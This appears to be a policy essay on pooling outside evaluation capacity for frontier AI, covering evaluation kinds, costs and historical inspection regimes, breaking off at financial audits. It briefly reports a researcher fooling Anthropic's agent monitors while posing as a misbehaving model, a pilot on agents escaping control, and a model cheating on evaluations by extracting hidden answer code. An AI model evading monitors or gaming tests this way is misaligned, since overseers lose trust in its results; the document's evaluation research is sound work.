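# Voluntary and Mandatory Pooling of Third-Party Evaluation Capacity for Frontier AI

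## What evaluation capacity is and what it means to pool it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Definitions of the frontier vary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any system no more than a year behind the state of the art, and laws set their own thresholds. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Developers also test their own models, but they want to release them on schedule, which Brundage and colleagues regard as a structural conflict of interest. Outsiders may also know things that the developer's staff don't, such as which steps in making a biological weapon are hard.

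Evaluation capacity is the skilled staff, test suites, computing power, secure facilities, and access to models and records that third-party evaluation requires. Pooling means that several developers share the cost or use of the same capacity. At present, each developer mostly makes its own arrangement with each evaluator under a one-off confidential contract.

### Kinds of outside evaluation

People use "evaluation" for several activities that place quite different demands on the evaluator and on the company.

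A capability test measures what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, mainly tests how much AI agents can do on a computer without human help. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one of its tests, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can finish versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

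A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with four experts at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this sort of work adversarial testing. Safeguard testers need the model with its protections on, while capability testers often want them off because a refusal can hide an ability. A developer that provides only one version of its model therefore makes one of the two tests harder.

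Audits of company practice examine the organisation behind the model, including how it guards its secrets, how it uses its own AI systems internally, and who decides whether a release is safe. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, defined this way, did not yet exist in December 2025, but they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

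Embedded evaluation places outside evaluators within the developer, with access meant to be close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators may do any of the work above. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*, a running list of its publications. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Nobody could have run this exercise through a customer's account. Longer-term embedded agreements followed in the autumn of 2026.

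### What can be shared and what a developer must grant

| Part of capacity | What it includes | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | People who understand AI testing and a field such as biosecurity or cybersecurity | Evaluators, for several developers |
| Test suites | Tasks, scoring rules and the software that runs them | Evaluators, for several developers |
| Computing power | Machines for test environments; paid or free use of the models | Evaluators for the machines; the developer for use of an unreleased model |
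| Secure facilities | Protected servers, document rooms, temporary accounts, handling rules | Evaluators or developers |
| Access | Model versions, internal documents, logs, interviews, time | Only the developer |

Staff are the scarcest of the parts that developers can share. The Frontier Model Forum describes the combination of deep AI knowledge and expertise in a field like biosecurity as rare, and says that it needs dedicated training routes. Besides economising on staff, sharing lets an evaluator who has seen several companies recognise a pattern that none of them would see alone. Developers also worry about this familiarity. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. An arrangement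 probably cannot keep all of the benefit and remove all of the risk, since both come from what the evaluator remembers.

Test suites are easier to share. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations in the cloud, as open-source software, and at least one government unit uses it. Sharing the tasks themselves takes more care than sharing the software, because if test questions get into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them. A widely shared suite therefore needs some safeguard to keep its questions out of the training data of the developers that share it.

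Evaluators need computing power both to run their test environments and to query the models they test. They can rent or share the machines that run the environments, but the developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and decides who may query it and how much. AI companies give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure use. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that this free use, along with its work on non-public models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

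Security is also part of capacity, since a developer will not give sensitive material to an organisation that cannot protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and later someone systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR (2026) believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Pooling spreads the cost of good security, but it also makes any breach worse, because an evaluator that serves four rival companies holds the secrets of all four.

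That leaves access, which no amount of sharing among evaluators can replace. The list that Brundage and colleagues give of what a company might open up runs from model versions with few safeguards to training documentation, computing logs, board minutes and interviews with staff. Charnock and colleagues break access into three components, namely access to the model, information about it, and time. They grade the first two together:

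- With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, and receives minimal information about the model.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receives substantial documentation.
- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it for testing, with comprehensive information alongside.

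Time is often the tightest limit on an evaluation, and it is easy to overlook. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but NPR reports that it then received four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A larger staff might have let SecureBio do more in four days, but only OpenAI could have given it more time.

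Granting access also takes staff time. The developer's employees must set up accounts, prepare documents, supervise visitors and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the few people who know how to do this may have no time for it. They suggest a single liaison at each company and standard terms, so that nobody has to renegotiate the protocol each time. Standard terms are one way pooling could make access easier, though pooling cannot itself provide access.

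### Pooling money, pooling tests and staff, pooling results

Developers pool money when they pay into a common fund and a separate body pays the evaluators out of it. Donors also pool money, which relieves developers of a cost without dividing it among them. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that a collaborative philanthropic fund raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers.

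Pooling tests and staff means having one team use the same methods across several companies. The clearest case so far is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to judge whether AI agents inside those companies could escape human control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The findings on capabilities drew on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), eight open-ended challenges, and what the companies disclosed about their own use of agents.

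Evaluators can also work together. In 2024 the British and American government institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyberattack and software tasks. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes this as the first exercise of its kind. It is a useful precedent for joint work, though it did not involve several developers sharing an evaluator.

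Parties pool results when they rely on one evaluation that each would otherwise have to repeat. Brundage and colleagues expect this to matter most to the businesses and public agencies that buy AI systems, few of which could examine a frontier model themselves. Developers could also benefit if a weakness that an evaluator finds at one company alerts the others. But an accurate conclusion about a system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, and a finding about one company's model proves nothing about a competitor's. Sharing results also requires the right to publish them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval before they publish anything.

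Each of these kinds of pooling can exist without the others. In METR's pilot, one team worked across four companies and published its conclusions without a common fund from developers. A common fund could also pay a different evaluator for each developer, even if the evaluators shared no tests or findings.

### Four decisions that a rule can compel or leave free

"Mandatory evaluation" sounds like a single policy. In fact a developer faces four decisions, and a rule may settle any of them or none:

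- whether to undergo evaluation at all;
- whether to pay for it;
- whether to accept an evaluator that someone else has assigned;
- whether to give access, and how much.

Suppose a statute's only requirement is that a third party evaluate each frontier model before its developer releases it. One company hires a demanding evaluator and gives it six weeks with the model's internals and the relevant records. A second company picks the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, which runs on donations and charges nothing, and gives it four days with the product that any customer can buy. Both have complied, because the statute requires an evaluation but lets each company decide who does it, who pays for it, and how much time and access the evaluator gets. Nothing in the statute would lead the two companies to share anything, even test questions.

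Other combinations are also possible. A levy, or compulsory contribution to a common fund, could make every developer pay while leaving each free to decline evaluation. A public body could assign evaluators by rota, but only to companies that had volunteered. Access comes in degrees, so a duty to give it may have little effect unless the rule also specifies how much. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues devised their access levels because the Code does not specify what that means in practice.

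Much current practice is voluntary in all four decisions. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, a voluntary commitment on the first decision. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, and experts have questioned the evaluators' independence for that reason.

### The size of the field

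Andrew Freedman told NPR that he estimates a few dozen organisations worldwide do third-party AI evaluations. He heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, private evaluators that would work under government licence. The number overstates the field's capacity, because most evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees and few get early or privileged access.

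Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and, in an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began as the US AI Safety Institute within the Department of Commerce and also tests models before release. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, specialises in detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Apollo and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transluce, a research nonprofit, also helps set the field's rules through its head of governance, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

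METR is much smaller than the British institute. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites a Business Insider count of around 35 employees, and METR's own staff page lists 25 technical and seven operations staff besides its leadership and policy teams. Its funding has grown far faster than its staff. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in all. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because commitments are promised money rather than a year's spending, but the increase is still large.

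Funds on that scale have not removed the shortage. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers and was constrained by talent, not money. Its advertised salaries reached $503,000 at the time. In October 2026, six METR employees had desks and company hardware at Anthropic. METR would need 24 people to place six at each of the four companies in its pilot, and its web page lists 25 technical staff in total.

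## What evaluations cost and how much sharing saves

Pooling saves money only on work that evaluators would otherwise repeat for each developer. An evaluator can write a set of hacking tasks once and use it on five companies' models, but it has to learn how each company stores its logs. The saving therefore depends on how much of the total cost goes to each kind of work.

### The arithmetic of pooling

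The cost of a year's evaluation has three parts. F is the fixed cost of building a test suite, which stays the same however many developers the suite serves. D is the developer-specific cost, such as negotiating access and learning a company's internal systems. V is the cost of testing one model once the suite and the access are in place. If n developers have m models each, and each developer arranges its own evaluation, the total is

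n(F + D + mV).

If they pool, somebody builds the suite once, but the group also pays a coordination cost, G, for agreeing terms, scheduling and administration:

F + n(D + mV) + G.

The difference between the two is the saving:

(n − 1)F − G.

D and V cancel out, so pooling saves the group only the cost of n − 1 copies of the test suite. It lowers total spending only when those copies would have cost more than the coordination.

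Two invented examples show how much the answer can vary. Both have five developers with four models each, a V of $1 million and a G of $5 million.

| Invented example | F | D | Separate | Pooled | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared tests | $20 million | $5 million | $145 million | $70 million | $75 million (52%) |
| Mostly embedded work | $5 million | $40 million | $245 million | $230 million | $15 million (6%) |

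A scheme doesn't need the whole industry to be worthwhile, because most of each developer's saving comes from the first few members joining. Each developer saves F − (F + G)/n, which in the first example is $7.5 million with two developers, $15 million with five and $17.5 million with ten.

The formula assumes that without pooling, every developer would pay for its own complete suite, which is already partly wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results on one suite for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, so most of the saving on that suite has already happened without a common fund. The formula fits better where companies build similar internal tests in parallel, or where several evaluators each write their own questions about the same danger.

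### Running the tests

The best-documented costs are those of running AI agents through public benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on its community pages, collects many of them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 a model. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) later counted about $46,000 for 242 runs in the leaderboard's records. A single software-repair task cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives newer figures for coding benchmarks, some higher.

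| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | Repairs 50 software faults | Median $163, highest $1,600 | Ndzomga |
| GAIA | Completes 165 general-assistant tasks | Median $140, highest $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Software tasks with long runs | Over $2,200 for the costliest model | *EarlyEval* |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
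| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |

A single run is weak evidence because agents' results vary between runs. On a customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face cites, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently across eight. Running everything eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard to about $320,000 and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000.

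Even then the leaderboard costs about $36,000 per model, far below the $1 million in the invented examples. Computing costs exclude staff time. METR launches six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in all, which should in theory finish in a day. But an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several reviewers have to check whether the model earned its score without cheating. This checking is getting harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts that more computing power would not have settled it.

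More open-ended tests also cost more per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, on a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Uplift trials, which compare how well people do laboratory work with and without a model's help, also need participants, bench space and supervisors. A V of $1 million would be much less surprising for an uplift trial than for a coding benchmark.

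Evaluators can cut V without pooling. Ndzomga found that using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed removes 44% to 70% of the tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. A ranking helps somebody choose between products, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all, which a ranking doesn't show. Ndzomga's predictions of actual scores were much less dependable than his rankings, explaining 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting but only 65% when the agents ran on unfamiliar software. The method also needs a record of how earlier agents did on each task, so an evaluator that sees many developers' models is better placed to use it.

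### Building the tests

METR once bought tasks from the public, so their price is unusually clear. It offered $300 for every hour a task would take a professional, or $2,400 for an eight-hour task. It had paid out more than $100,000 by the time it stopped taking submissions in November 2024.

Somebody then has to establish how hard each task is, which METR does by paying professionals to attempt it while software records their screens and audio. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers kept 286 of about 460 attempts at tasks from HCAST, one of its task collections, after discarding failures, rule-breaking and attempts at tasks outside the study. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers put the spending on human timings at over $150,000, excluding bounties and infrastructure.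 The researcher added that good tasks are so expensive that the team made roughly the minimum number needed for acceptable error bars.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can cost far more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that a client had asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that to do this responsibly his team would have to buy the vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A benchmark with forty of them would cost $2 million to $4 million for the vulnerabilities alone. Once a software maker fixes one of these vulnerabilities, it no longer provides the kind of test the client wanted.

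Expert labour also carries a premium. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) studied more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals doing AI training and evaluation work through micro1, a company that supplies such workers. These experts earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and 35% to 50% more where the tasks were hardest and the credentials scarcest. The data come from a single supplier and show that expert judgment is scarce, but they don't include the price of a finished test.

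### The cost of each new developer

Evaluating a new developer's models requires work that an existing test suite does not reduce. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and used several forms of access, including one that exposed the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR must also set up access controls for each unreleased model and debug its connection to the model.

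Some of this work can move from D to F. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for its four-company pilot, so METR didn't have to write new questions. A standard contract would also move part of the legal work to F. The questionnaire answers are still specific to each company, and somebody has to check them.

Deep investigations leave much less to share. METR's November 2026 report examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* said that colleagues had worked on the report for months. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR could reuse its methods at Google but would have to gather evidence and negotiate redactions again. Brundage and colleagues want deeper auditing, with less reliance on company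 statements and a fresh review after each major release or serious incident. If developers follow that advice, D will grow and recur, and pooling will save a smaller share of the total even if the dollar savings stay the same.

Six embedded evaluators at METR's highest advertised salary, $503,000, would cost about $3 million a year. Reaching the invented $40 million would take about eighty people on that salary, so the figure is plausible only if D also includes a great deal of computing, secure space and the company's own staff time.

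We can now redo the calculation for the same five developers and twenty models with published prices instead of invented ones. If F is $250,000 (METR's bounties and human timings), D is $3 million and V is $36,000, separate evaluation costs about $17 million, and pooling saves $1 million of that, minus the cost of coordination. But this F excludes the salaries of the METR staff who designed and repaired the suite. If F is $5 million, separate evaluation costs about $41 million and pooling saves $20 million before coordination costs. The larger F is probably closer to the truth, given that METR said it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. On these numbers, pooling could save between 6% and nearly half of the total before coordination costs, depending on how much staff time goes into the tests.

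### Why test suites wear out

An evaluator can't build a suite once and keep using it, because the tasks become too easy for newer models and the questions leak. This makes F matter more.

METR's shortage of long tasks is the best-measured case. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. The original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. By November 2025, frontier models could finish many of the existing tasks, and METR was building longer ones. In January 2026, it released a suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more (METR 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

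The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But within weeks METR described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 hours to 66. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

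*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a replacement on 20 November 2026, a year after METR had reported that it was building longer tasks. The replacement adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Meanwhile, the length of task that frontier models could complete had been doubling about every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. At a fixed rate of $300 an hour, the price of a task at the edge of a model's ability would rise at the same rate, from $2,400 to $19,200 in a year. Paying AI to write the tests does not yet solve this problem. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

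Leaks do a different kind of damage, because a leaked task can look as hard as ever. METR marks how private each HCAST task is, from tasks only METR has seen to tasks whose solutions are online and easy to memorise. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the METR researcher counted only 32 of the original 170 tasks as fully private HCAST tasks. The contributor pointed out that METR could not know whether a task's author had reused the idea elsewhere. Testing can also expose tasks, because they pass through the servers of whoever runs the model. For open models, METR therefore looks for a host that keeps no data.

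Esposito and Zhang put both kinds of wear into one expression. A question's power to tell frontier models apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. If progress has halved that part and z is 0.4, the question keeps 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of its original power. They also assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last. Their wage data fit this assumption without proving it.

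Pooling saves more when evaluation suites wear out and have to be rebuilt. If a suite must be built r times a year, the saving becomes r(n − 1)F − G. In the invented example with mostly embedded work, three builds a year would raise the saving from $15 million to $55 million, out of the $295 million that separate evaluations would cost.

### Who benefits from a good test

When a benchmark serves as a public standard, Esposito and Zhang describe it as a public good, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be excluded. Whoever builds it pays the full cost but keeps only a fraction of the benefit, which they call α. Society gains from further spending as long as another dollar yields at least a dollar of total benefit. A private builder with an α of 0.1 stops much earlier, once another dollar yields less than ten dollars of total benefit.

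Pooling narrows this gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of five developers captures 5% of the benefit. Together they capture 25%, so they would keep paying until an additional dollar produced less than four dollars of total benefit. Regulators, customers and the public would still receive three quarters of the benefit without paying, which is a reason for some of the money to come from outside the industry.

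Only some parts of an evaluation are excludable. An evaluator can refuse to run a secret test suite for a developer that hasn't paid, but anyone can read published findings.

Published findings can also save V, which the formula treats as unavoidable. Hugging Face describes a company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same models on much the same benchmarks, then reporting only a score, which nobody else can build on. It argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all the techniques for shortening benchmarks combined. But this would require evaluators to publish detailed logs, which reveal the questions. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures and protecting the live questions, which preserves the tests but prevents much of the reuse. Evaluators could recover some of that reuse by exchanging logs under confidentiality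 agreements.

### What sharing can make worse

Suppose a test suite has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that makes a dangerous model look safe. If five developers use five independent suites, there is a 41% chance that at least one suite is flawed, but only a one-in-100,000 chance that all five are. If they share a suite, both chances are 10%. The average number of misjudged developers is the same either way, but sharing makes failures rarer and means that each one affects the whole industry.

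Such flaws are common enough to worry about. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, some because the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. With the new suite and new testing software, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

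Outsiders also dispute how METR measures AI progress. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. The HCAST contributor also distrusted the human times that METR had estimated, but found almost the same trend after dropping every task that relied on them. That check doesn't address the sample's size and make-up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's use inside those companies. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The companies collected those figures themselves, on a different kind of work, so the figures don't refute METR's results, but they raise a question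 that further runs of METR's own suite could not have raised.

Sharing a team can also create queues. A team that needs two weeks for each model would spend 40 weeks a year on the twenty models in the invented examples, but if all five developers released a model in the same fortnight, the last would wait ten weeks for its result. Releases do cluster in practice. In August 2025 METR posted results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the same day, and after its May 2026 update it still had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, which come from three different companies. Five separate teams would avoid the queue, but each would have only eight weeks of testing to do a year. A pool can instead keep some spare staff and count them as part of G.

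Security risk follows the same pattern as shared errors. If every evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, sharing one doesn't change the average number of companies exposed. But an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is a more valuable target, so attackers will probably try harder. Pooling lowers the average risk only if better protection more than offsets that extra effort. With a benchmark of the kind EquiStamp's client requested, the evaluator would also store dozens of working exploits for other people's software, which a thief could use even with no interest in AI companies' secrets.

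A second evaluator reduces the risk of shared error, and the savings from pooling may cover its cost. In the first invented example, a pooled programme costs $70 million. Two complete programmes, each with its own test suite and staff, would cost $140 million, which is less than the $145 million that five developers would spend on a single evaluation each. If each programme had a one-in-ten chance of missing a danger and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it one time in a hundred. Where embedded work makes up most of the cost, a complete second programme would raise the total to $460 million. Having the same embedded staff run a second suite would be cheaper, adding about $25 million to the cost of one programme, but it would catch only flaws in the tests, not in the staff's judgment.

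Real evaluators are less independent than this. They recruit from the same small group of people, and METR now runs its tasks on software developed by Britain's AI Security Institute, so a fault in that software could affect both. Evaluators can also compete for access to a model. Researchers told Axios that a developer often gives all its outside testers one shared connection, with a usage limit they quickly reach. Adding a second evaluator on those terms would leave each with less testing time than the first had alone.

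## How other industries share inspection, and why AI differs

Companies in other industries have shared inspectors since the nineteenth century, and some people who want AI developers to do the same use these arrangements as a model. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) starts from the German associations that inspected steam boilers. Nuclear operators and listed companies share inspection differently. In all three cases the inspectors were private, but outside pressure helped bring in nearly everyone.

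### Steam boilers in Germany

On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. An inspector could have found the crack that caused the explosion, but Baden had no boiler inspections. A year later, according to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, 22 local entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Few other owners wanted to join. In 1868 Baden's trade ministry called on every boiler operator, by decree, to join. Membership rose, and the association could then employ its first engineer, Carl Isambert.

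Koivula and Tlaie leave the decree out of this story. The omission matters because their proposal relies on AI companies to pool money voluntarily, and the Mannheim founders struggled to recruit even though they could point to a recent death in their own city.

The members mainly shared one inspector, Isambert. He toured Baden and found wedged safety valves, design faults, and staff who did not know how to run a boiler safely, so he taught as well as inspected. On his second tour he had far fewer complaints, and a year later he reported that no boiler he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. His equipment was also easy to share, because the same pressure gauge worked in a brewery and in a textile mill. Schlusser, in *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossherzogthum Baden*, reprints an 1874 regulation that required each association to give its experts an officially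 certified pressure gauge, which they used to check the gauge on every boiler.

By then inspection itself was compulsory in Baden. Owners had to admit an official expert and pay for the visit, but if they belonged to an association, its expert checked new boilers before use instead. *Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums, betreffend die Genehmigung und Untersuchung von Dampfkesseln*, an 1894 order published in the Gesetzblatt für das Herzogthum Oldenburg, sets out a fuller version of this arrangement in another German state. Every fixed boiler needed an external inspection every two years and an internal one every six. State inspectors did this by default, but the ministry could exempt members of an approved association, whose own engineers then did the work. It could withdraw the exemption at any time. Associations had to report their inspections each year and tell the state inspectorate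 at once when they stopped covering a boiler, so an owner could leave an association but would then come under state inspection.

In Prussia, some boiler owners voluntarily had their boilers inspected more thoroughly than the law required. Poerschke (1911), in *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland*, explains that an 1856 law made owners accept and pay for external inspections, in which an official checked the safety devices while the boiler ran. These inspections missed internal defects. In some places, owners formed associations to add internal inspections, in which the boiler was shut down and examined from the inside.

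TÜV Rheinland, a descendant of these associations, counts 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 in 1899, so the rate fell from 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. Some of the improvement came from better engineering rules. For the associations' first fifteen years, each expert decided alone what made a boiler safe. Binding principles for testing materials came only in 1881, and guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler bodies followed in 1884. According to DW, an explosion at Eschweiler, near Aachen, killed many workers in 1881.

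Around 1900 the German states began to hand their inspection duties to the associations. This saved the states money and kept officials out of the factories. The associations moved on to lifts, electrical systems and cars, and in the 1930s took the name Technischer Überwachungsverein (technical inspection association), or TÜV. When Baden gave the Mannheim association the job of inspecting cars, twelve boiler engineers went to Benz & Cie., a car maker, to learn how. Their general training carried over to cars, but for the specifics they depended on a company whose products they would inspect, as AI evaluators often do.

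Car inspection also showed that an inspection requirement does little unless someone can see who has ignored it. Inspection every two years became compulsory in 1951, but many owners did not bring their cars in. According to Meile der Innovationen, this changed in 1961, when inspectors began putting a sticker on the number plate with the month and year of the next test. Owners with expired stickers were fined.

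### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO sets standards of good operation, circulates lessons from incidents, and sends teams to evaluate each plant. Its members fund this work and lend experienced staff to the teams that evaluate other utilities' plants. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but uses them to put peer pressure on chief executives.

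The utilities had a strong common interest in preventing a second bad accident, because voters and regulators would hardly have distinguished the company responsible from the rest. INPO's *Member Services* describes an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". The utilities also had less to hide from one another than AI developers do. Most held regional monopolies at the time, so a visiting engineer from another state seldom worked for a competitor.

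Owners also had reasons to join beyond common interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, licenses every plant and can order one to shut down. It also requires owners to carry property insurance so that they can pay to clean up a reactor after an accident. Nuclear insurance differs from ordinary commercial cover because plants insure through national pools or through mutual companies that the industry set up, as World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* explains. The American mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is listed in INPO's *Our Partners* and covers property damage, decontamination and the cost of long outages. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an insurance pool, says that it reinsures a NEIL programme for the entire US commercial fleet.

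According to many accounts of the industry, NEIL insures only INPO members and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. This is the least certain part of the argument. If it is true, an owner who left INPO would have to find another insurer to satisfy the regulator, and there are almost no others. No law required utilities to join INPO, but refusing would have been so costly that they had little practical choice.

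American plants ran much more reliably twenty years after the accident than before it. But the regulator also tightened its own rules over that period, so we can't know how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO also never replaced government inspection. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine American and European audit regimes, including cybersecurity audits of nuclear plants. In those audits, public bodies still judge the results themselves and gather evidence together with the plants' internal staff.

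AI developers' fates are partly linked, as the utilities' are, because a disaster with one company's model would hurt the others. But AI developers have no equivalent of NEIL. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI harms altogether because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to reward independent assessment with lower premiums, but they concede that this is hard when one failure could cause damage worldwide at once. Insurers cannot require inspections as a condition of coverage if they cannot price the risk.

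### Company accounts

Financial auditors check the statements a company prepares about its own finances. The modern profession developed in the nineteenth century, when investors sent large sums abroad, notably to build American railways, and wanted someone to check how the money was spent. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish audited accounts.

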